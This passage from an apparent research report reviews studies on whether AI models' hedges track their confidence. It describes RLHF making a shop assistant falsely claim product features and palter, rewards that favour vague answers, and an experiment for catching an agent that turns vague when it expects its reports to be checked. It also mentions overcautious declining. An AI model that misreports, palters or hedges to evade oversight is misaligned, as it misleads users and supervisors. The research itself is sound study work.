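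In theory, this reward encourages vagueness. "There may be some issues in certain cases" would earn 1, the same as a flawless page of detail. Each extra claim also adds a risk of error. A model that is 95% sure of each of 20 independent claims has only a 36% chance of getting them all right.

But the model's answers were still informative. When it wrote biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the claims it dropped were wrong. In a separate test of general chat, a judge liked its shorter answers about as much as the original model's.

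A second term in the training objective prevented a collapse by penalising the model for drifting too far from its original way of answering. When Chen and colleagues weakened that term, the model learned to write short, uninformative answers that still earned the reward. Tripling the term restored the detail. Whether this reward produces useful or empty caution therefore depends on the strength of a penalty that is unrelated to whether the answers are true.

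The same model also learned to say "I don't know". On PopQA, a test of factual questions, the models were prompted to do so when unsure. The original model rarely did, but the trained model declined to answer 55% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When required to give its best guess, the trained model was as accurate as the original, so training hadn't erased its knowledge.

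This agrees with *Honesty over Accuracy*, whose training method, Reinforced Hesitation, taught small models to abstain, while a warning in the prompt had done little to make leading models do so. Perhaps a model that can decline openly and with little penalty has less reason to give vague answers. Binary RAR would have rewarded a vague answer as much as "I don't know", but on short questions the model mostly chose "I don't know".

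Training can also make answers more detailed. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), a separate team at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B in several ways and tested it on six sets of open-ended questions. A fact-checking program broke each answer into claims and searched the web for support, and another model chose between the answer and one from the original Llama.

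| Training | Share of claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating its own most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| The same, then learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

In the first recipe, the model wrote ten answers to each question and learned to imitate the one with the highest share of supported claims. Making fewer claims is an easy way to raise that share, and the trained model gave a quarter fewer supported facts than before.

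Reinforcement learning used a different reward:

reward = supported claims / (all claims + 1) + 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

The "+ 1" is there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also makes the first term rise with the number of correct claims. An answer with one correct claim gets 0.5 from that term, and an answer with ten correct claims gets 0.91. A purely vague answer, with no checkable claims, gets 0, whereas Binary RAR gives it full marks. That probably helps explain why this model ended up with more facts.

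Without the second term, the model still gave more supported facts, but the judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a bonus for detail raised the number of supported facts to 38.3 but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model said that he was an immigration lawyer, that details of his work weren't readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead, which it then did at length.

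### What raters like

Rewards based on human approval depend on how people react to hedges, and in the early 2020s people reacted badly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with answers that differed only in how sure they sounded. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers with phrases like "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and answers with phrases like "I think" or "maybe" scored −1.86.

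For most reward models, if one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer it is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). By this formula, the gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged answers means that a rater should prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time.

The people whose choices trained this reward model penalized hedging much less than the model did. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Comparing pairs, Zhou and colleagues found that raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The two results can both be right because the test answers differed only in their hedges, while real answers differ in many other ways. Still, raters' mild dislike of hedging can become a heavy penalty once a reward model has learned it and training applies it to every answer.

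The models of the time fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after RLHF. The earlier versions used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the RLHF versions did the reverse.

All of this concerns hedges on clear claims. "I think it's Nouakchott" is easy to check, and a reward model that marks it down penalizes a useful signal of doubt. The test didn't cover whether the same reward model would have marked down a fluent answer that never named a city.

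Training on human approval has also favoured evasion in some circumstances. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused to discuss controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to crowd workers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Those replies were mostly refusals such as "I can't answer that", and Anthropic then trained a model to explain its objections instead. Raters seem to have disliked hedging on trivia but liked evasion on dangerous topics, and the models learned from both preferences.

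### An assistant that sells televisions

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed before-and-after study of training AI systems for approval. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for the truth.

Their main test is a simulated shop. A buyer sees three products and their prices, and asks an AI assistant which of them has a certain feature. The assistant has a product list that the buyer can't see. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it out. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 3,600 such scenarios before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Here is what Llama-3-8B told buyers, as a percentage of cases before and after training.

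| What the product list said | "It has the feature" | "Unknown" | "It doesn't have it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Not mentioned | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

The middle row shows honest admissions of ignorance nearly disappearing. The bottom row, which may be better evidence about evasion, covers cases where the list plainly showed that the feature was absent. Before training, the assistant called the feature unknown in 26.3% of these cases. Some of that may have been confusion, but a seller who wanted to avoid giving bad news would also answer this way. After training, such answers were rare, and false claims had replaced them. Rewarding satisfaction without checking the facts therefore made this kind of evasion less common and lying more common.

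Even so, "weasel words" increased by 26.8%, though Liang and colleagues don't specify whether they mean percentage points. They use "weasel words" for vague qualifiers and unnamed authorities, such as "could" or "many experts say". One of their examples helps explain how hedges and false claims can increase together. A buyer wants a television with HDR, a feature that improves contrast, but the list of three sets doesn't mention HDR. Before training, the assistant said it had no information about HDR, though it still recommended one of the sets. After training, it said that two of them "are likely to have HDR capability" and "can be equipped with HDR".

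The assistant hedged in the earlier answer to tell the buyer that it didn't know. In the later answer, "likely" wasn't based on any evidence and only made a sales pitch safer.

Weasel words also increased in two other tests, by 9.9% across a range of advisory roles and by 9.8% on political questions. They increased by 13.9% without any training when the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. We would expect this from Blume and Board's model of noisy language, in which speakers become vaguer as their interests diverge from the listener's.

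To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues compare what a model says with what it seems to believe. They ask the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and take the probability it gives to "yes" as its belief. Then

index = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim across many cases. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that half of the televisions have HDR and 10% sure about the rest. If it says "yes" for the first half and "no" for the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it says "yes" to half of each group, r is 0 and the index is 1. A perfect liar, who always says the opposite of what it believes, also gets 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

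RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs still matched the product list fairly well, so the increase reflects a weaker link between its beliefs and its answers rather than greater confusion. However, the index covers only "yes" and "no" answers, so it can't show whether a vague answer hides a belief.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of language changed the value of what the buyer chose, holding the other kinds fixed. Before training, weasel words lowered that value slightly, by 0.15 on their scale. After training, their effect was indistinguishable from zero. The reduction from paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, grew from 0.49 to 0.89. Confident claims without evidence lowered the value by between 0.5 and 0.6 both before and after training.

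I don't think this shows that vague words are harmless, because the categories overlap. In the paper's example of paltering, a buyer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The trained assistant recommends the cheapest machine as one that "may meet your requirement", praises its other qualities and never mentions that the list doesn't give its filter type. The word "may" helps mislead the buyer, but the regression can attribute the damage to paltering.

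The measurement of weasel words is weak as well. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the answers, following instructions that count words like "might" and "some" as suspicious. When ten people labelled each of 30 answers, their agreement on weasel words was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model matched the majority of them 83% of the time, but most answers fell into the same category, which makes a high match rate easier to reach. The two Llama models are also small and by now old. The shift from "unknown" to false claims is too large for these problems to explain, but the rise in weasel words is less certain.

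### When both pressures act on one model

Developers often train a model on both accuracy and approval. If saying "I don't know" lowers the approval reward, and making a refutable claim risks lowering the accuracy reward, the model might score best with a sentence that sounds confident but is vague enough to be hard to refute. "Can be equipped with HDR" is one such sentence, although the training that produced it rewarded only satisfaction.

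The Meta results count against this worry. That reward also combined accuracy with approval, and the model gave more supported facts without a drop in the judge's approval. But the fact-checker looked up every claim and gave no reward to answers that made none, while the shop assistant's training rewarded buyers' immediate satisfaction. Combining the two rewards may be safe when an answer must make definite claims to earn the accuracy reward, and risky when that reward only penalizes mistakes.

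The evidence is still indirect for AI agents that report to a supervisor, such as the one rewriting the shop's payment code. It comes from captions, search queries and sales talk, not from a model's reports on its own work, which an agent usually knows more about than its supervisor does. Settling the matter would require running a paired test like the one in *ClaimDiff-RL* on such an agent and measuring vagueness before and after training.

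It would also need a better measure than a list of words. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts "possibly" as a hedge whether the captioner was 55% or 99% sure of a detail, but the hedge is a problem only when the captioner was 99% sure.

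## Whether a model's hedges track its confidence

Researchers can't directly observe how confident an image-captioning model was when it wrote "possibly a café", so they have to estimate it. They use the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or its internal activity. These estimates don't always agree, which affects how to interpret every result below.

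### Estimating a model's confidence

Before writing each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "2" is a natural estimate of the model's confidence in option 2. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took this estimate from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 1,000 factual questions. The raw probabilities were far too extreme, so the team divided the scores that produce them by 4.1, a constant fitted on other questions. In a choice between two options, that correction turns 98% into 72%.

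Token probabilities work best for short answers, because a model can word the same fact in many ways, which splits the probability among the wordings. Some companies don't release the probabilities.

Another approach, used in the faithfulness score, is to ask the question another 20 times and count the answers that contradict the original. This works on almost any model, but agreement isn't always a sign of confidence, because training may make a model's answers less varied without giving it better grounds for them. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after RLHF and found that the later version gave answers with fewer distinct meanings.

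A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, usually to predict whether the model's answer will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used activity from after the model had read a trivia question but before it wrote anything. Their probe also worked on other sets of factual questions, and it predicted correctness better than the model's stated confidence did. Its scores tracked which questions the model answered with "I don't know".

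Probes do worse outside that setting. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that simple probes work less well when a model reasons at length, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes failed on tasks very different from the ones they were built for. A probe can also score well without detecting confidence, because the length of the model's reasoning, the form of its answer and the difficulty of the question all help predict whether the answer is right (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 2026). The probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) detected corrupted steps in chains of arithmetic almost perfectly, but gave no useful information about whether the final answer was right.

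Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o and three other models rate their own answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings correlated with the corrected token probabilities at only about 0.3 to 0.4, yet each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe explained 58% of the variation in the token-based estimate and 39% in the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. If so, a hedge may match one estimate of a model's confidence but not another.

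### Errors without a hedge

Comparing a model's wording with the truth is simpler than measuring its confidence. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Wrong with Confidence* with five models whose weights are public: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each model 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without the name or thing the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led. Nobody told the models to express uncertainty, and two of the researchers labelled the hedges in the answers.

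The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, and the share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%). But a supervisor who rechecked only the hedged answers would recheck about one answer in six and catch about a quarter of the errors.

A common summary of how well a warning sign works is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. The AUROC is the chance that the wrong one carries the stronger hedge, with a tie counting as half. A useless sign scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Here the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so

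- the wrong answer has a hedge and the right one doesn't in 0.247 × 0.889 = 22% of pairs;
- the two tie in about 70% of pairs, which adds 35%.

That makes about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues, who also have a separate level for emphatic wording such as "definitely", get 0.56. The score is low mainly because most pairs tie, with no hedge on either side.

The 75.3% depends on a rubric that puts "likely" and "generally" in the same class as a plain statement, so some of the "unhedged" errors did contain a mild warning. The two raters also agreed only moderately on hedging at first (0.498, where 1 is perfect) but reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring again.

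Most importantly, the study has no estimate of the models' confidence, and a model that was sure of its wrong answer had no reason to hedge. The incomplete questions partly address this problem, because a model that doesn't know which chief a question means should be unsure. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of these errors and 22.3% of their errors on complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated whom the model had assumed the question was about.

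Tomani and colleagues had found something similar in Llama 2 by counting hedge words. Across five sets of questions, the count separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.53. It was much better at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, with an AUROC of 0.75. Measuring how much the meaning varied across repeated answers gave only 0.60 on that task. So Llama 2's hedging depended mostly on the kind of question and had little relation to doubt about a particular answer. In the newer study, some of this response may have taken the form of requests for clarification, which Sadi and colleagues don't count as hedges.

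### Wording against repeated answers

In 2024, Yona and colleagues used their faithfulness score to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three of Google's Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. Most of a good model's answers are confident, so a model that never hedges would get a high score from an ordinary average. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten confidence bands and gave each band equal weight.

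When simply asked for an answer, every model scored between 0.52 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 a model would get for never hedging. If decisiveness is always 1, each answer's score equals its confidence, and the average over all levels of confidence is 0.5. When models were told to hedge where they were unsure, the best results were 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. Even then, the link between decisiveness and confidence was weak.

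These higher scores are less impressive than they look. Consider a model that words every answer as a coin toss, with decisiveness fixed at 0.5. Its score is

1 − average of |0.5 − confidence| = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75,

which beats every model in the study, although its hedges contain no information about which answers to doubt. A supervisor who trained an agent on this score alone could end up with one that hedges everything to the same degree.

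Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the exercise with 16 models and ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. Without instructions to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost certain even when they gave different answers to the same question. With the best of four simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. Liu and colleagues chose their estimate of confidence after dropping others that matched the models' wording poorly, so these results probably overstate how well the models' hedges track their confidence.

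The study also shows why the faithfulness score isn't enough on its own. Researchers can test the model Tulu 3 at several stages of its training. After it had learned from examples, its average decisiveness and average confidence correlated at 0.40 across the tests. The correlation was −0.08 after the next stage, which trains on people's preferences between answers, and 0.14 at the end. Over the same stages, the best faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.55. Someone looking only at the score would conclude that later training slightly improved the model's hedging, and would miss that the correlation between its wording and its confidence had mostly disappeared.

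Prompts and training can improve the match, but first there is the question of what a hedge means to the model itself.

### A private code

All these scores depend on how a human reader would interpret a phrase, so they may underrate a model that uses hedges consistently but unconventionally. If a model used "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, a supervisor who knew this could still use the word to judge the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models have consistent meanings of their own for such words.

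They define the value of a marker, such as "I think" or "it is likely", as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that marker:

value of marker = sum of confidence over those sentences / number of those sentences.

Confidence is again measured from the model's repeated answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes "probably" in 40 sentences about trivia, and on average 70% of its repeated answers support each sentence. Then "probably" has a value of 0.7 on trivia. If its value is 0.9 on mathematics, the word doesn't indicate a fixed level of confidence.

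Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, and they counted the absence of a hedge as a marker too. They then used seven measures to describe the values.

| What the measure captures | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Error in predicting the model's confidence from its marker, on new questions of the same kind | 0.08 to 0.16 |
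| The same error on a different kind of question | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation in one marker's value between tasks, relative to its average | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between different markers within one task, relative to their average | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Agreement between tasks on the order of the markers (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation of markers' values with accuracy across tasks | 0.07 to 0.70 |
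| Correlation of markers' values with the faithfulness score across tasks | −0.66 to 0.68 |

A model's hedges track its confidence tolerably well within one kind of task, but less reliably across tasks. In 12 of the 13 models, the value of a single marker varied more from task to task than the values of different markers varied within a task. A supervisor would therefore learn about as much from knowing what kind of question the model was answering as from knowing whether it wrote "probably" or "perhaps".

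The order of the markers is more consistent across tasks, with agreement of 0.68 or more for 11 of the models. But much of that agreement came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Without the "no hedge" marker, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although the small Qwen3-1.7B kept its ranking. A supervisor can therefore put some trust in the difference between "Refunds work" and "Refunds probably work", but much less in the difference between "probably" and "perhaps".

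Newer models don't clearly do better. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors, but their markers also differed least in the confidence they stood for, which makes prediction easier.

Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt from *MetaFaith*, known to raise the faithfulness score, that tells a model it has good access to its own uncertainty. In all four models they tested, the prompt moved the markers' values closer together, by almost a third in one case and more than half in another. This would happen if the prompt made models hedge more evenly, like the coin-toss model that scores 0.75.

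### Certainty that changes in a rewrite

A supervisor may read only another model's summary of what an agent wrote, and that summary may leave out the agent's hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models keep hedges when they rewrite text. They had models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, rewrite them as news, or put them in plain language for patients. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then saw each pair of versions in both orders and judged which sounded more certain.

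In plain paraphrases of scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the sentences changed in certainty, depending on the model. When the models rewrote findings as news, between 44% and 75% did. Changes were less common in the radiology reports, at 12.5% to 38%. One report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an empty space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase presented the disease as the certain cause.

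Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. However, GPT-5.4-nano did both about equally often on scientific sentences, and Llama 3.3 70B lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it. Larger models did not always do better. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (56% against 75%), but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

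These judgments are noisy. When 129 people rated a sample of the same pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini's labels were closer to the consensus than a typical person's, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single label.

Two further results are directly relevant to chains of AI agents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a radiology sentence, it raised the certainty in 20% of cases, rising to 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. When models summarized 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues haven't yet compared the judge for these longer texts with human readers.

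Belem and colleagues asked the models to assess each scientific claim and found no meaningful link between those assessments and whether a rewrite made the claim more or less certain. Added certainty therefore doesn't indicate that the model agrees with the claim. Telling the models to preserve certainty as well as meaning made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of rewrites still changed the level of certainty.

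Anyone studying an agent's hedging has to start with its original output, because a summarizer can remove or add hedges. Suppose a payment agent writes "Refunds will probably work", and a summarizer turns this into "Refunds work". If a refund fails, the supervisor will blame the agent for a flat claim it never made. If the summarizer instead added a hedge to a direct claim, the agent would look evasive.

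### Strategy or noise

Hedges that track confidence this poorly could be strategic or just noise. A model that picked up "perhaps" from human writing without learning when to use it would get much the same scores. If the hedging is meant to protect the model, it works poorly, because three quarters of the model's errors are unhedged.

Strategic hedging differs from faithful hedging in how it responds to incentives when the model's confidence stays the same. A faithful model hedges more when it is less sure, whatever the stakes. A strategic model becomes vaguer when someone will check its claims or penalize its errors, and more specific again when a specific answer is safe. If hedging is noise, it will depend little on either confidence or stakes.

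A model can properly respond to a larger penalty by declining to answer. By the break-even formula, a model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty for an error is 1 point and decline when it is 9, but it should report 80% confidence in both cases. It is suspicious if the model's stated confidence drops as the penalty grows, or if a clear claim turns into "some issues in certain cases".

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to this test in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and an error lost a set number of points, which they varied from 0.1 to 100. They also asked the models to state their confidence. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the questions ranged from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems.

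The models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty for wrong answers rose. This is good news, since it means they weren't defensively lowering their numbers, but they also kept answering. On the hardest questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, while a penalty of 10 meant it should have answered only when it was at least 91% sure. For penalties of 10 or more, its choices about whether to answer matched its stated confidence just 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made a negligible difference.

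This counts against the idea that current models work out how to avoid a stated penalty as they answer. It doesn't rule out a habit learned in training, because such a habit would appear equally at every penalty level. Wang and colleagues didn't measure hedge words, and their questions had definite answers, which left little room for vagueness.

Penalties in training have much larger effects. On one logic puzzle in *Honesty over Accuracy*, training with a penalty cut wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8% and raised abstentions from 0% to 70.3%. The trained models gave up with remarks such as "This is taking too long". They declined openly, but the scoring counted vague answers as wrong, so they would have gained nothing by being vague.

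Kumaran and colleagues show that a model can apply different thresholds for declining to the same level of confidence. They first estimated GPT-4o's confidence on each question without letting it decline. Then they asked the questions again and told it to decline whenever it was less than a given percentage sure. As the percentage rose, GPT-4o declined more often at the same level of earlier confidence. It was overcautious. When it was 80% sure, it declined half the time even though the threshold was only 46%. They also altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. Pushing it towards high confidence lowered the rate of declining to 7.0%, and pushing it towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%.

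These results may differ from Wang's because these models received a threshold, while Wang's had to work one out from a penalty. Wording also matters, since the original instructions had almost no effect on Gemma, and the team tried 20 paraphrases before choosing the one that worked best. In any case, following an instruction to decline isn't strategic in the sense this report is concerned with.

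The same problem affects the evidence that models become specific when it is safe. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a student's experiment with 900 responses from three small models, used a judge to rate hedging from 0 to 4. On matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work, the average rating was 2.38 when the prompt invited caveats and 0.43 when it demanded a straight answer. The models could evidently be specific when told to be, but nothing in the experiment made a specific answer any safer.

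*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models explained probabilities less often when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A model that hedges strategically might do this, but so might one that has learned to be gentle with worried people. In a small test in *MetaFaith*, promising models a reward for hedges that match their confidence raised faithfulness scores by 0.04 to 0.07, but step-by-step instructions with no reward raised them about as much.

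| Study | What changed between conditions | Estimate of confidence | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Penalty for errors | The model's stated number | Declining, stated number |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Threshold for answering | Token probabilities, self-ratings, probes | Declining |
| *Demands Are All You Need* | Invitation to add caveats or demand for a straight answer | None | Hedging |
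| Sadi and colleagues | Missing information in the question | None | Hedging, errors, requests for clarification |
| Liu and colleagues | Prompt and type of question | Repeated answers | Decisiveness |
| Liu and Cohan | Type of question | Repeated answers | Choice of marker |

A full test would combine the penalty in the top row with the confidence estimates and wording measures in the other rows. *Machine Bullshit* comes close with its index of how far a model's claims depart from its beliefs, but it covers only "yes" and "no" answers.

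The confidence estimate has to come from a neutral run, before any mention of penalties or checks. When Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's confidence after giving it a threshold, the estimate already reflected the instruction, and the threshold seemed to have little effect of its own. A researcher who matched answers on that estimate could easily miss a strategic shift.

One could first ask the payment agent 20 times, with nothing at stake, whether the change will make any payment fail, and record how often its answers agree. One group of copies would then be told that engineers will check their answer against the log and deduct points for errors, and another group that nobody will check. If, at the same level of agreement in the neutral run, the agent names failing refunds when it expects no check but mentions only "some issues" when it expects one, noise would be a poor explanation.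 Counting hedge words wouldn't be enough to detect this, because "There will be some issues in certain cases" contains hardly any. The judge would have to decide whether the log could prove each answer wrong.

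## The numbers people read into probability words

To score how well a model's wording matches its confidence, researchers need a number for how certain a phrase like "probably" sounds. Using one number per phrase is convenient, but two readers can differ by 50 percentage points in the probability they assign to the same phrase. Even an honest hedge can therefore mislead an overseer.

### Two ways to measure a word

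The simplest method is to show people a phrase and ask for a percentage. In Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026), an online quiz, more than 5,000 people gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases. The participants were volunteers, most had English as their first language, and many were highly educated, so the general public's answers may vary more. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the answers were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5.

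A single number hides how much of the scale a word covers for the person giving it. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, tried to map the whole territory of a word. They showed people a phrase and two spinners, wheels of chance with different shares of the wheel coloured in, and asked which spinner the phrase described better and by how much. From many such comparisons they worked out a membership function, which gives every probability a fit between 0 (the word doesn't describe it at all) and 1 (a perfect example). One reader's function for "likely" might look like this:

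| Probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with "likely" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

To get a single number out of it, we can weight each probability by its fit:

average = sum of (probability × fit) / sum of fits = 2.16 / 3 = 72%.

With the same weights, the typical distance from that average is about 11 points, which measures how vague the word is to this reader. The fits don't have to add up to 1, because they aren't probabilities. A reader can think both 70% and 75% are perfect examples of "likely".

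*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports some evidence that these functions do more than describe how people respond to spinners. The functions predicted which of two phrases a person would choose for a new spinner. They also helped predict how quickly people could say which of two probabilities was larger, and they were generally consistent with how much people bid for lotteries whose odds a forecaster had described in words.

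The two methods mostly agree about where a word falls on the probability scale. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz tested 18 expressions in three ways, asking people which number fits best, which range of numbers is acceptable, and which expressions suit a given number. The results were highly consistent.

### Stable averages, scattered readers

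*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collects the average probabilities that people in 20 studies gave to 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers, and the studies asked their questions in different ways. Even so, the average for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages were close enough to start assigning the expressions official meanings. They made an exception for "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people.

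They also found that modifiers such as "very" roughly halve a word's distance to the end of the scale. This rule still works on the 2026 quiz if "highly" stands in for "very". "Likely" averaged 72.6%, so the rule predicts 86.3% for "highly likely", and people gave it 85.3%. "Unlikely" averaged 19%, so the rule predicts 9.5% for "highly unlikely", and people gave it 9.2%.

Later reviews are less reassuring. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies of 35 expressions. The averages rise roughly linearly across the scale, but for 29 of the 35 expressions the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Some of the pooled values are also odd. "Impossible" averages 7%, compared with 1% in Mosteller and Youtz.

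*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of how lay people understand health risks, and is the source of the last two columns below. The quiz figures come from Thimons's (2026) analysis in *Tidy Tuesday* and leave out the lowest 10% and highest 10% of answers.

| Phrase | Quiz: median | Quiz: middle 80% of answers | Health studies: pooled average | Health studies: lowest and highest study average |
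|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 18% | 13–27% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% | – | – |
| Possible | – | – | 43% | 37–62% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | – | – |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | – | – |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% | 70% | 66–74% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 72% | 66–94% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | – | – |

People agree about probability words at the ends and exact middle of the scale, but disagree about those in between. In the quiz, they disagreed most about "realistic possibility", although British intelligence analysts use it as an official term meaning 40–50%. That range is below the quiz's median for the phrase.

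Readers take "may happen" to mean a probability of something like 40%, although "may" strictly commits the writer to nothing. The payment agent's supervisor could therefore read "There may be some issues in certain cases" and form a definite impression of how likely problems are.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists "possible" with "likely", "unlikely", "very likely" and "very unlikely" as five expressions whose readings overlap enough to form the basis of a standard scale. That is hard to reconcile with the average readings of "possible", which range from 37% to 62% across studies. Readers may interpret "possible" much more consistently when they see it beside the other four expressions, whose meanings are far from its own, than when they see it alone.

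Official definitions of probability words don't help readers who have never seen them. The European Commission's guideline for medicine leaflets reserves "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. Lay people in the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled took "rare" to mean 10% on average, which is at least 100 times too high. In two of the studies, with 1,053 participants in total, about 70% of interpretations of the Commission's terms fell outside the official range.

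### Differences between people and within one person

The spread in the quiz answers combines two kinds of variation. You may use "likely" for higher probabilities than I do, and each of us may use the word for a wide range of probabilities.

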